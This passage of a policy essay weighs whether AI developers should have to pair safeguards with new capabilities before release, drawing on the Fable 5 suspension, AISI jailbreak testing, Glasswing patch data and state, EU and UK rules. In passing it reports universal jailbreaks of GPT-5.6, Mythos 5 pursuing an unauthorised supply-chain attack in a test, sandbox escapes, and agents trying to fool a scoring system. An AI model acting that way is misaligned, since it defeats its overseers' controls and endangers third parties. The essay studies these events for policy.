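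They propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade reports, warn every affected developer and publish statistics once the developers had fixed the problem. Software security has had a body like this since 1988. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and could get work from the proposal, but their complaint about self-grading is still sound.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that anyone can use without a confidentiality agreement. Its programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons is still confidential. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure, which seems likely given the timing.

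### Loosening the biology safeguards

Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it didn't yet have a classifier precise enough to separate dangerous ones from the rest. Waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

On August 7 Anthropic introduced a more precise version of Fable 5's biology safeguards. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 could now explain laboratory results, answer students' questions and give doctors more help. It still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not use it for much of their research.

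Judging by the size of the fall, most of the biology requests blocked in June were probably ones that Anthropic now considers safe to answer. These blocks affected people with ordinary health questions for two months. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but its announcement doesn't include the share it misses. Without that number, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier became more accurate or just more permissive.

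A regulator might face the same choice at every release. A developer can launch early with broad safeguards and refine them later, as Anthropic did here. But it loses customers when they block too much and may not notice when they block too little, so commercial pressure will mostly push it to loosen them.

### Did Glasswing get the flaws fixed?

Project Glasswing was a mitigation outside the model, and it could reduce harm only if people repaired the flaws it found. Some partners repaired them quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Companies like Mozilla can change their own code and have paid staff to do it.

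Much of the internet runs on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Security firms and Anthropic's own staff checked 1,752 of these. About 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated, so its severity ratings were often too high.

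Anthropic's public dashboard counts open-source flaws of every severity. The May figures below come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects with disclosed flaws | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
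| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number of disclosed flaws without a known patch roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Some of these may have patches that Anthropic hasn't noticed. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably excludes flaws still unpatched at the time, including 455 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported. Several maintainers said they were overstretched, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

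VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, is more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but just 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

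The figure of 217 probably understates the repairs. It comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which VulnCheck noticed in September disagreed with the dashboard. Another problem with the ledger is that about 1,654 findings were duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November because of duplicates. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Anthropic had a fair reason to withhold details, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, but this also makes its results hard to check.

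VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 officially catalogued flaws it could trace to Anthropic. Glasswing may have helped defenders fix the rest in time, or most may never have been very useful to attackers. Nobody has estimated how many attacks the programme prevented.

Glasswing therefore probably made some important software safer, mostly where the owner could afford to fix it. The number of flaws found is a poor measure of its success, much as the number of doctors trained was a poor measure of the opioid programmes' success. A rule that lets a developer count early access for defenders as a mitigation should also require the developer to help pay for patching.

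Defenders also had a much shorter head start than Anthropic's estimate of six to twelve months implied. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's attack tests, and by late May GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT, although its safeguards prevented ordinary users from freely using those skills.

Giving defenders a model with fewer safeguards has its own risks. In October AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain during one of its cyber tests. Vetting customers does not prevent this kind of harm. Anthropic has continued to widen access. By early October it had merged its programmes for defenders into three access levels, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos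 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, broke out of its test environment less often in controlled tests.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6, in two stages. On June 26, while Fable 5 was still suspended, it gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the US government. The government had asked for this limited start, a few weeks after an executive order on voluntary early access. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its participation as voluntary. The company also said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and developers.

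The public release followed 13 days later, on July 9. Anthropic gave two weeks as the average time to patch one serious flaw, so the delay can't have helped defenders much. It did give more time to testers at four private organisations, who had been attacking the safeguards since June 3. OpenAI fixed everything they found before the launch.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the most capable version, block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Some of what they block is harmless, so OpenAI lets users retry a blocked request on a weaker model. On deliberately difficult examples, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of dangerous biology cases but only 80.6% of dangerous cyber cases. However, an attacker would usually have to get past the system many times to complete a cyberattack.

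The safeguards did worse in AISI's tests. In every round, AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests. Finding one often took only hours, and jailbreaking didn't seem to make the model any worse at hacking. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak that AISI reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones if it kept looking.

OpenAI released the model anyway. On the severity scale, these jailbreaks would probably rank well above the bypass that took Fable 5 off the market, because they worked for many tasks and enabled long attacks. But OpenAI had let AISI's experts read the monitoring system's reasoning and see which requests it flagged. Real attackers would have neither advantage, so they would probably need longer to find such jailbreaks.

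### How long do safeguards hold?

AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025, so the useful measurement is how long it takes experts to find one. For biological misuse, that time rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies, who leads AISI's team of simulated attackers, describes in *State of Jailbreaks* an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months.

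The later results in the table mostly concern cyberattacks, so they don't form a single trend with those figures.

| Model | Tester | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | Found in about six hours |
| Fable 5 | Public bug bounty | None in over 1,000 hours |
| Fable 5 | AISI | Progress towards one in a brief first test |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Found in every round, often within hours |

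Fable 5 has the best record here, and nobody had reported a universal jailbreak of it by June 30. This may be partly due to its wide safety margin, which other developers could copy if they accepted as many false alarms. The bug bounty result is also weaker evidence than it looks. AISI's specialists had made progress in a short time, and a few days of their work may find more than a thousand hours of work by people of mixed ability.

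Safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and credited the improvements to companies' work. Protection also varies by subject. At one point, jailbreaks took five hours to find for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

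Attackers are getting better too. In February 2026 AISI described an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models.

A safeguard that takes experts seven hours to break will stop most casual misuse. It mainly delays a determined group, and the developer may notice the attempts and close the accounts in that time. Its value therefore depends on how quickly the developer detects and fixes a jailbreak, which the time testers took to break the safeguard doesn't measure.

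Outside evaluators once had about five weeks with a model before launch and now sometimes get as little as five days, according to an expert quoted in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. A requirement to test safeguards before release would have to cover the version that customers get.

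## What do laws and proposals demand at release?

None of the three US state laws on frontier AI requires a developer to prove that its safeguards work before it releases a model. The European Union comes closer. Companies that sign its code of practice promise to release a model only if they consider the remaining risk acceptable, and the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model after its release. The US federal government tests models only by agreement with their developers, but in June 2026 it forced one off the market.

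The rules in this table are in force or take effect on January 1, 2027, except that the Illinois audits start a year later.

| Rule | Who defines adequate safeguards? | Must they work before release? | Who checks? | What must developers report afterwards? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, within the code's terms | Yes for signatories, in their own judgement | The developer, usually outside testers, and the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, within 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission |
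| California SB 53 | The developer | No | Nobody routinely, but the attorney general can sue | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Nobody under this law |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | No | Nobody routinely, but the attorney general can sue | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Nobody on safety grounds |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | No | Outside auditors, yearly from 2028 | Critical safety incidents, within 72 hours | Nobody on safety grounds |
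| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | Nobody | No | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nothing | Nobody under this order |

### The European rules

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer to test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. The developer must also reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The article doesn't specify how good the safeguards have to be.

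The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills in much of the detail. Companies that sign it must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, use safeguards that hold up against jailbreaks, and normally let outsiders test the model. They must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, usually before the model goes on sale. They promise not to release a model if they find its risk unacceptable.

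The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to ship mitigations with new capabilities, but each company sets its own standard for whether they are sufficient. The company must send the AI Office a report, but it can release the model without waiting for a response. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused, though a company that refuses must still satisfy Article 55 of the EU AI Act in some other way.

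The Commission has more power after release. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to add safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, though a recall would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €10 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €300 million.

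### State laws that enforce a company's own plan

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes the approach. The state trusts companies to design their own safeguards, because they have most of the expertise, and then tries to verify their claims. This is meant to produce enough evidence about AI risks for legislators to write better rules later.

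New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards themselves. The framework must explain how the company sets capability thresholds, applies mitigations and reviews whether those mitigations are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. A company could choose a very high threshold and weak safeguards and still comply, as long as it described them honestly.

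The law adds one thing to the voluntary frameworks by requiring each company to follow its own. If a framework rules out releasing a model without certain safeguards, releasing it without them becomes illegal. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court rather than the company could then decide what the company's wording meant.

However, the company can change the wording without anyone's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's law has the same rule, and it was already in force in February 2026 when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. Anthropic gave other reasons for that decision, but a law that punishes companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to make fewer promises.

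The penalties are small. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under the law. Illinois has the same maximums, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce the law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so someone harmed by a violation can't sue under it.

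*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That argument is good where nobody yet knows which safeguards work, but weaker for cyberattacks, because OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have prevented most of the damage in July.

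### The ban that New York removed

New York nearly had a much stronger law. Its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". According to the National Law Review, this meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways, such as with a biological weapon. The bill would also have required the developer to put safeguards in place before deployment. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* quotes Michael Atleson, a lawyer at DLA Piper, calling these obligations "fundamentally different" from a duty to describe risks.

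Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act only after negotiating changes to it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that California's language replaced much of the bill's text. Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The final version repeals the original article and replaces it with one that does not ban releasing a model at an unreasonable risk.

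Under one section of the final law, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. This requirement resembles a licence but isn't one, and the statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, not safety. A company that doesn't file can be charged $1,000 a day. The section is still useful because it also makes large developers pay for the office.

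The original ban might have been less effective than it seemed, because nobody would have reviewed a model before release. Each developer would have decided for itself whether the risk was reasonable, and the attorney general could have challenged that decision only later. The FDA, by contrast, has to be convinced before release. Still, under the original bill, a release could have been illegal regardless of what the company had written in its framework.

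The law's scope also leaves gaps. It exempts companies that only host someone else's model or build products on it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish a short report on each new frontier model but doesn't need a safety framework, even if the model is as dangerous as a large company's.

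### Incidents and audits

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, but its list of incidents is short. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they lead to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in specified ways. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

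It isn't clear that OpenAI would have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. No one seems to have been hurt, and lawyers could argue about whether the last category applies, since the agents were trying to fool OpenAI's scoring system but were also in the middle of a cyberattack test. The European code is broader. It gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which would probably cover an attack like this if the model was on sale in Europe.

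A developer also would not have to tell New York about a universal jailbreak that nobody had yet used to cause such harm. Drug regulators ask whether a safety programme is meeting its goals, but the state laws mostly concern whether a disaster has happened, so a safeguard could fail repeatedly without the state finding out.

The New York definition does avoid one problem with Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks, on which a jailbreak becomes less serious once another company's model can do the same thing. The law disregards dangerous information that is already public, but only if it is available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so a rival's careless release doesn't excuse other companies.

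New York also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. A rule about release would not cover those models. The summaries are confidential, and the first public report on incidents, which will be anonymised, isn't due until 2028.

Illinois's law has the same basic parts as the other two states' laws, but it alone requires a yearly independent audit (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company substantially complied with the law's requirements for frameworks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass every year. The makers of rapid-acting fentanyl similarly did the work their programme required while the drug went to patients it could kill.

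A yearly audit is also slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 within about five months in 2026, so an auditor would often examine decisions about models the company no longer considers its best. The auditor may still learn whether the company habitually cuts corners.

### Voluntary testing in Washington

President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, was less demanding than any of these laws. The law firm Taft describes the terms in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Officials had 60 days to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but the White House postponed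 the signing in May because of concerns about American competitiveness.

The order tells officials to measure what a model can do, but not to decide which safeguards would be sufficient. It also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but this clause limits only that section. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate power over exports to suspend Fable 5. The order's promise of voluntary testing did not prevent this.

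The White House issued a second order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on September 29, together with an accord between the government and AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the launch the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. In October a White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told the companies to report incidents. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

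The accord isn't binding, but it has started to produce dated commitments. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that on December 3 the task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

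If the companies keep to this agreement, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. Agreeing was much faster than passing a statute would have been, but a company can miss the deadline or ignore its auditor's findings without breaking the law.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three laws that would go much further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

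Democratic representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Democratic senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Both would leave testing to independent verification organisations instead of the government.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to requiring that mitigations ship with new capabilities and that someone outside the company judge them. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people. CAISI could limit how fast a company's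 models improved.

Testing before internal use matters because OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The SAFE AI Act would allow emergency halts almost immediately, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim considers this delay the bill's biggest problem. The delay would give the regulator time to hire staff and write standards, but developers would release several more generations of models in the meantime.

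None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A June draft by Trahan and the Republican representative Jay Obernolte would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy, and the administration has said it prefers agreements to regulation. For now, the bills probably have a low chance of passing in anything like their present form.

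### What AI companies and scientists want

In July 2025, before any of the state laws took effect, Anthropic proposed requiring large developers to publish a safety plan and summaries of their tests, and making it illegal to lie about compliance. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which is quite close to this proposal. The proposal would have made companies more honest about their safeguards but wouldn't have made anyone else responsible for judging those safeguards.

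Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has called for an industry standards body. Developers know best what their safeguards can do, and common standards would stop each company from choosing a pass mark to suit its latest model. They would also make it harder for a company to gain customers by being less careful than its rivals. But the members would all benefit from a low standard, so someone outside the industry would need the power to reject it.

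OpenAI has called for mandatory evaluation by CAISI. This would fix a weakness of the June order, which lets a company with a worrying model decline to be tested. But mandatory testing would not by itself stop a company from releasing a model that did badly. Britain's AISI found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released the model anyway. For evaluation to work as a requirement to pair mitigations with capabilities, a bad enough result has to delay the release.

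Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed neural networks, wants AI models to need approval, as drugs do. The developer would have to convince a regulator before selling a model, which no US law so far requires. The regulator would also have to weigh the model's benefits against its risks, which is very hard for a product that writes essays, debugs software and answers medical questions.

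### The British committee

In November 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for most of what a pairing requirement would contain. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), identifies ten gaps in British law, including the lack of proof of safety before release, independent checks on companies' claims, compulsory incident reporting, and a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, mainly of open-weight models, and controls on models that companies train and use internally.

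Britain's AISI is one of the best evaluators, but it isn't a regulator. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI will get access to a model before release, or that anything will be done if AISI and the company disagree about the model's safety. They disagreed in this way about GPT-5.6. The committee thinks the government should decide which risks society accepts and answer to Parliament for that decision.

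The committee acknowledges that most leading developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. A British power to halt deployment could block a model's sale in Britain, but a hacker abroad could still use the model against British targets. This is one reason the committee also wants an international convention on AI safety, which it hopes Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

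The prime minister, Andy Burnham, took up some of these ideas on November 30. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript. Burnham proposed four principles: human control of AI at every level, transparency with rapid reporting of incidents, independent verification, and AI as a force for good. The independent experts who do the verification might work inside the AI companies, as in the SAFE AI Act. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, asked whether the companies would cooperate, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some of them thought intervention was needed.

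Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, and they commit the government to very little. Control, for example, means that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Intervening could mean anything from switching off a faulty agent to banning a model.

### The cost of delay

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who now works at OpenAI, has objected that waiting for approval uses up the short time a model has to earn money. A drug can earn money for many years, but an AI model may lead the market for only a few months. In 2026, GPT-5.6 and then GPT-6 Astra were each OpenAI's best public model for roughly two months. A 30-day review would have taken about half that time, and the 90 days in the first draft of Trump's order would have been longer than the whole period.

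This overstates the loss if every model has to wait. If all of OpenAI's models came out 30 days late, each would still be the company's best for about two months, because its successor would be late too. OpenAI would lose about a month of sales from better models once, when the rule began, and its customers would always get new models a month later. Outside testing can also overlap with the company's own, as it did for GPT-5.6.

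Delay hurts a developer more if some competitors don't have to wait. AISI estimated that two leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber tasks. A 30-day wait would use up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, and a 90-day wait could use up most of it. Customers are also harmed by delay, just as patients with melanoma would have lost years of life if they had waited for full proof that new drugs worked. Defenders, in particular, need the best models early to find flaws before attackers do.

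A pairing requirement can reduce these drawbacks by applying only to models that cross a capability threshold, and by letting approved defenders use those models during the review. The review should also have a deadline, and legislators would have to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. If the model can then go on sale, a developer may gain by answering the regulator's questions slowly. If it can't, an understaffed regulator could hold up the whole industry.

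### Too few evaluators

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, has warned that the evaluator may be too small to keep pace. CAISI, for example, finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai had released the weights. AISI couldn't verify how well GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked, because OpenAI kept changing them. Even the FDA, which is much older and larger than either, often took many months to review a REMS assessment.

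A regulator that can't assess models properly may be worse than none, because its approval would reassure customers while giving them little information, and developers could cite it in their defense after an accident. It would also have to rely heavily on companies' own tests, and the developer's tests of GPT-6 Astra made the model look considerably better behaved than AISI's did.

The simplest reply is to make developers pay. From January 2027, New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its AI office, with the state setting each developer's share, and a federal regulator could do the same on a much larger scale. But money won't immediately produce people who can find a universal jailbreak, and AI companies are trying to hire the same people.

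FRONTIER and MONITOR would use private verifiers, which could probably grow faster than a government agency. But verifiers that depend on developers for their income risk a conflict of interest. Drug companies paid for the surveys that made the fentanyl programme look successful, and insurance claims data showed otherwise. A regulator could lessen this conflict by choosing the verifier, billing the developer and repeating some of the tests. This would require far fewer experts than testing every model.

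### Capture by large firms

A rule that only big companies can afford to follow, such as one requiring months of testing, may protect them from competition. These companies' engineers will know more than the regulator's about what is feasible, so the standards may come to resemble what the largest developers already do. The regulator's staff may also hope to work for those developers one day.

People already move between these jobs. Ziosi and colleagues note that, of the contributors to the Carnegie report on SB 53, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't suggest that the report is biased, and experts can be expected to take jobs in their field. But a small field makes it harder to keep a regulator independent.

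The states try to protect small companies by applying most duties only to developers with over $500 million in revenue. This helps with competition, but revenue is a poor guide to danger because a small company can train or adapt a very capable model. A capability threshold would be fairer. It would require little of a start-up with a harmless model, but a start-up whose model could attack a power grid would need the same safeguards as OpenAI.

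Companies could capture the rules even without a regulator. Under the June order, companies help the government choose which partners get early access to a model, and under the accord they agree their deadlines with the White House. Drug companies used safety programmes to keep samples from generic competitors until Congress gave those competitors a way to sue. Published standards and a right of appeal would give small AI developers a similar way to object.

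### Political misuse and secret standards

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, fears that a government with power over releases will use it against companies it dislikes. This would be especially dangerous with AI because people use it to write and argue. An official could threaten to delay the release of a model whose answers were politically unwelcome and give safety as the reason. Since the standards are secret, the company might never prove that the real reason was political.

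Cato's main example is the suspension of Fable 5. As Cato tells it, Anthropic had worked with officials on testing and had received assurances that the model was safe. The government then used an export power that nobody in the industry had expected, acting on verbal evidence and without an expert report. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get its model back, and outsiders did not know what had made the model too dangerous to sell or what would make it safe enough. Cato argues that companies will now expect retaliation if they decline the "voluntary" tests, and it calls the result a "licensing system in disguise".

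Cato is right about the process, even if officials had good reasons for acting. Anthropic's account of the bypass suggests it was minor, and the government published nothing that would let anyone check. This account contains no evidence that the suspension was political, but no procedure existed that would have prevented a political one. Hashim and colleagues, who favour much stronger regulation than Cato, take a similar view of current practice. They describe the MONITOR Act's compulsory approval as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does.

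Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its cyberattack tests, developers could train their models to do badly on them, and attackers might learn from them. But it could publish the level of ability that triggers a review and how well safeguards have to hold up, while keeping the test questions secret, as schools do with exams.

Cato wants Congress to create a system by statute, limited to significant risks, with clear criteria and checks on the regulator's power. It considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed and undesirable for AI, but finds the present arrangement worse in some ways, because the FDA at least has to make technical decisions about specific risks under a law that Congress wrote and oversees. Cato argues that even under a strict vetting system, officials should have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal.

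A narrow requirement to ship safeguards with new capabilities could meet most of these demands. The statute would name the dangers it covers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the regulator would have to publish its standard for safeguards before applying it. If the regulator blocked a model, it would have to explain in writing which safeguard had failed and how, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. Cato might still object to the power to block models. But a company in Anthropic's position would know what it had to fix, and a judge could ask the government for its evidence.

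## How far does the drug model carry over to AI?

The drug model carries over fairly well to an AI model that runs on the developer's servers, and badly to one that anyone can download. The developer of a hosted model can check every request, measure what a safeguard does and stop access within hours, all of which is harder with a drug. But attackers try to defeat AI safeguards, and the people they harm are usually strangers. Another company may also release the same capability without safeguards a few months later.

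Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, report that Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House National Economic Council, called for developers to prove models safe before release, as drug companies must. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, complained in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an early draft, that most talk of an FDA for AI rested on vague metaphors. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, then explained that drug approval depends on a regulator that can identify the product and the company, measure the risks, see the tests and catch anyone who sells without permission.

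Carpenter and Ezell concluded that frontier AI might not yet meet these conditions but could later. They were assessing full approval, in which a regulator evaluates the whole product. A pairing requirement is less demanding, so some of their objections apply to it less strongly.

### Naming the risk

A drug safety programme begins with a specific danger, such as liver damage. Doctors can detect liver damage with a blood test, and they know roughly how often it leads to a transplant or death. Carpenter uses a simple formula from insurance to show how much a regulator needs to know before it can calculate a risk:

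X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, each Y is the cost of one event, and X(t) is the total harm. If events arrive at a steady average rate, the expected total is that rate times the length of time times the average cost. For example, if a drug causes two cases of liver failure a month and each costs $500,000, the expected cost over a year is 2 × 12 × $500,000, or $12 million. For an AI model that might help someone release a pathogen, nobody has a reliable figure for either the rate or the cost.

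Past harm may also be a poor guide to future harm. Carpenter borrows the name "Lucretius problem" for the assumption that the worst event so far is the worst that can happen. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of regulators' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter proposes having people describe in detail harms that have not happened yet, much as armed forces do in war games. But a frightening story alone should not justify a ban, and the exercise should include how people would respond to the danger.

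This objection is strong against a rule that tries to cover every catastrophe an AI model might cause, but much weaker against a requirement that names one danger. Cyberattacks leave evidence that a regulator can count, such as working exploits and break-ins. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a novice in a biology laboratory, but they have no record of biological attacks from which to estimate a rate. A plan for named risks does nothing about dangers nobody has thought of, so the developer has to rely on general monitoring for those.

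A drug also has stated uses, so the FDA can ask whether a painkiller relieves cancer pain and whether the relief is worth the risk to those patients. The maker of a general-purpose model rarely promises anything so specific. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) therefore concludes that the FDA's methods fit particular applications best, and that it may be impossible to find every harm from a base model in advance. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) still recommends an approval gate on the base model, because a fault there can spread to every product built on it. It also recommends a second gate for high-risk applications.

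The two institutes are partly discussing different dangers. Whether a model treats job applicants unfairly depends heavily on how an employer uses it, so a regulator should test the hiring software. The ability to write exploits comes with the base model, and an attacker can use it without another product. A requirement to ship mitigations for cyberattacks should therefore apply to the base model, and the regulator doesn't have to judge how useful the model is for writing essays. Drug use is also less confined to approved purposes than the comparison suggests, since doctors may legally prescribe drugs for other purposes, as many did with rapid-acting fentanyl.

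### Which version did the regulator test?

Because a drug stays the same molecule, the FDA can combine data from thousands of patients who took it. But a developer can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or change its safeguards from one week to the next, and customers can often adapt the model further, so test results for one version may be of little use in judging another.

A regulator could define a new product too broadly or too narrowly. Carpenter points out that if every adapted version of a model counts as new, the regulator has to spread its staff over so many models that it will miss real dangers. If only a few original models count, a dangerous adaptation can escape review.

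The FDA clears many medical devices because they are like a device already on sale. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes the resulting "predicate creep": each device resembles the one before, but after several generations the newest has drifted a long way from the use that the FDA originally approved. Exempting AI models that closely resemble their predecessors would allow the same drift, and much faster. It would be safer to compare each version with the last one that outsiders fully tested, and to require new tests when a developer adds abilities or loosens a safeguard. Developers should be free to tighten a safeguard without permission, because waiting would leave a known jailbreak open.

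### A gate on supply

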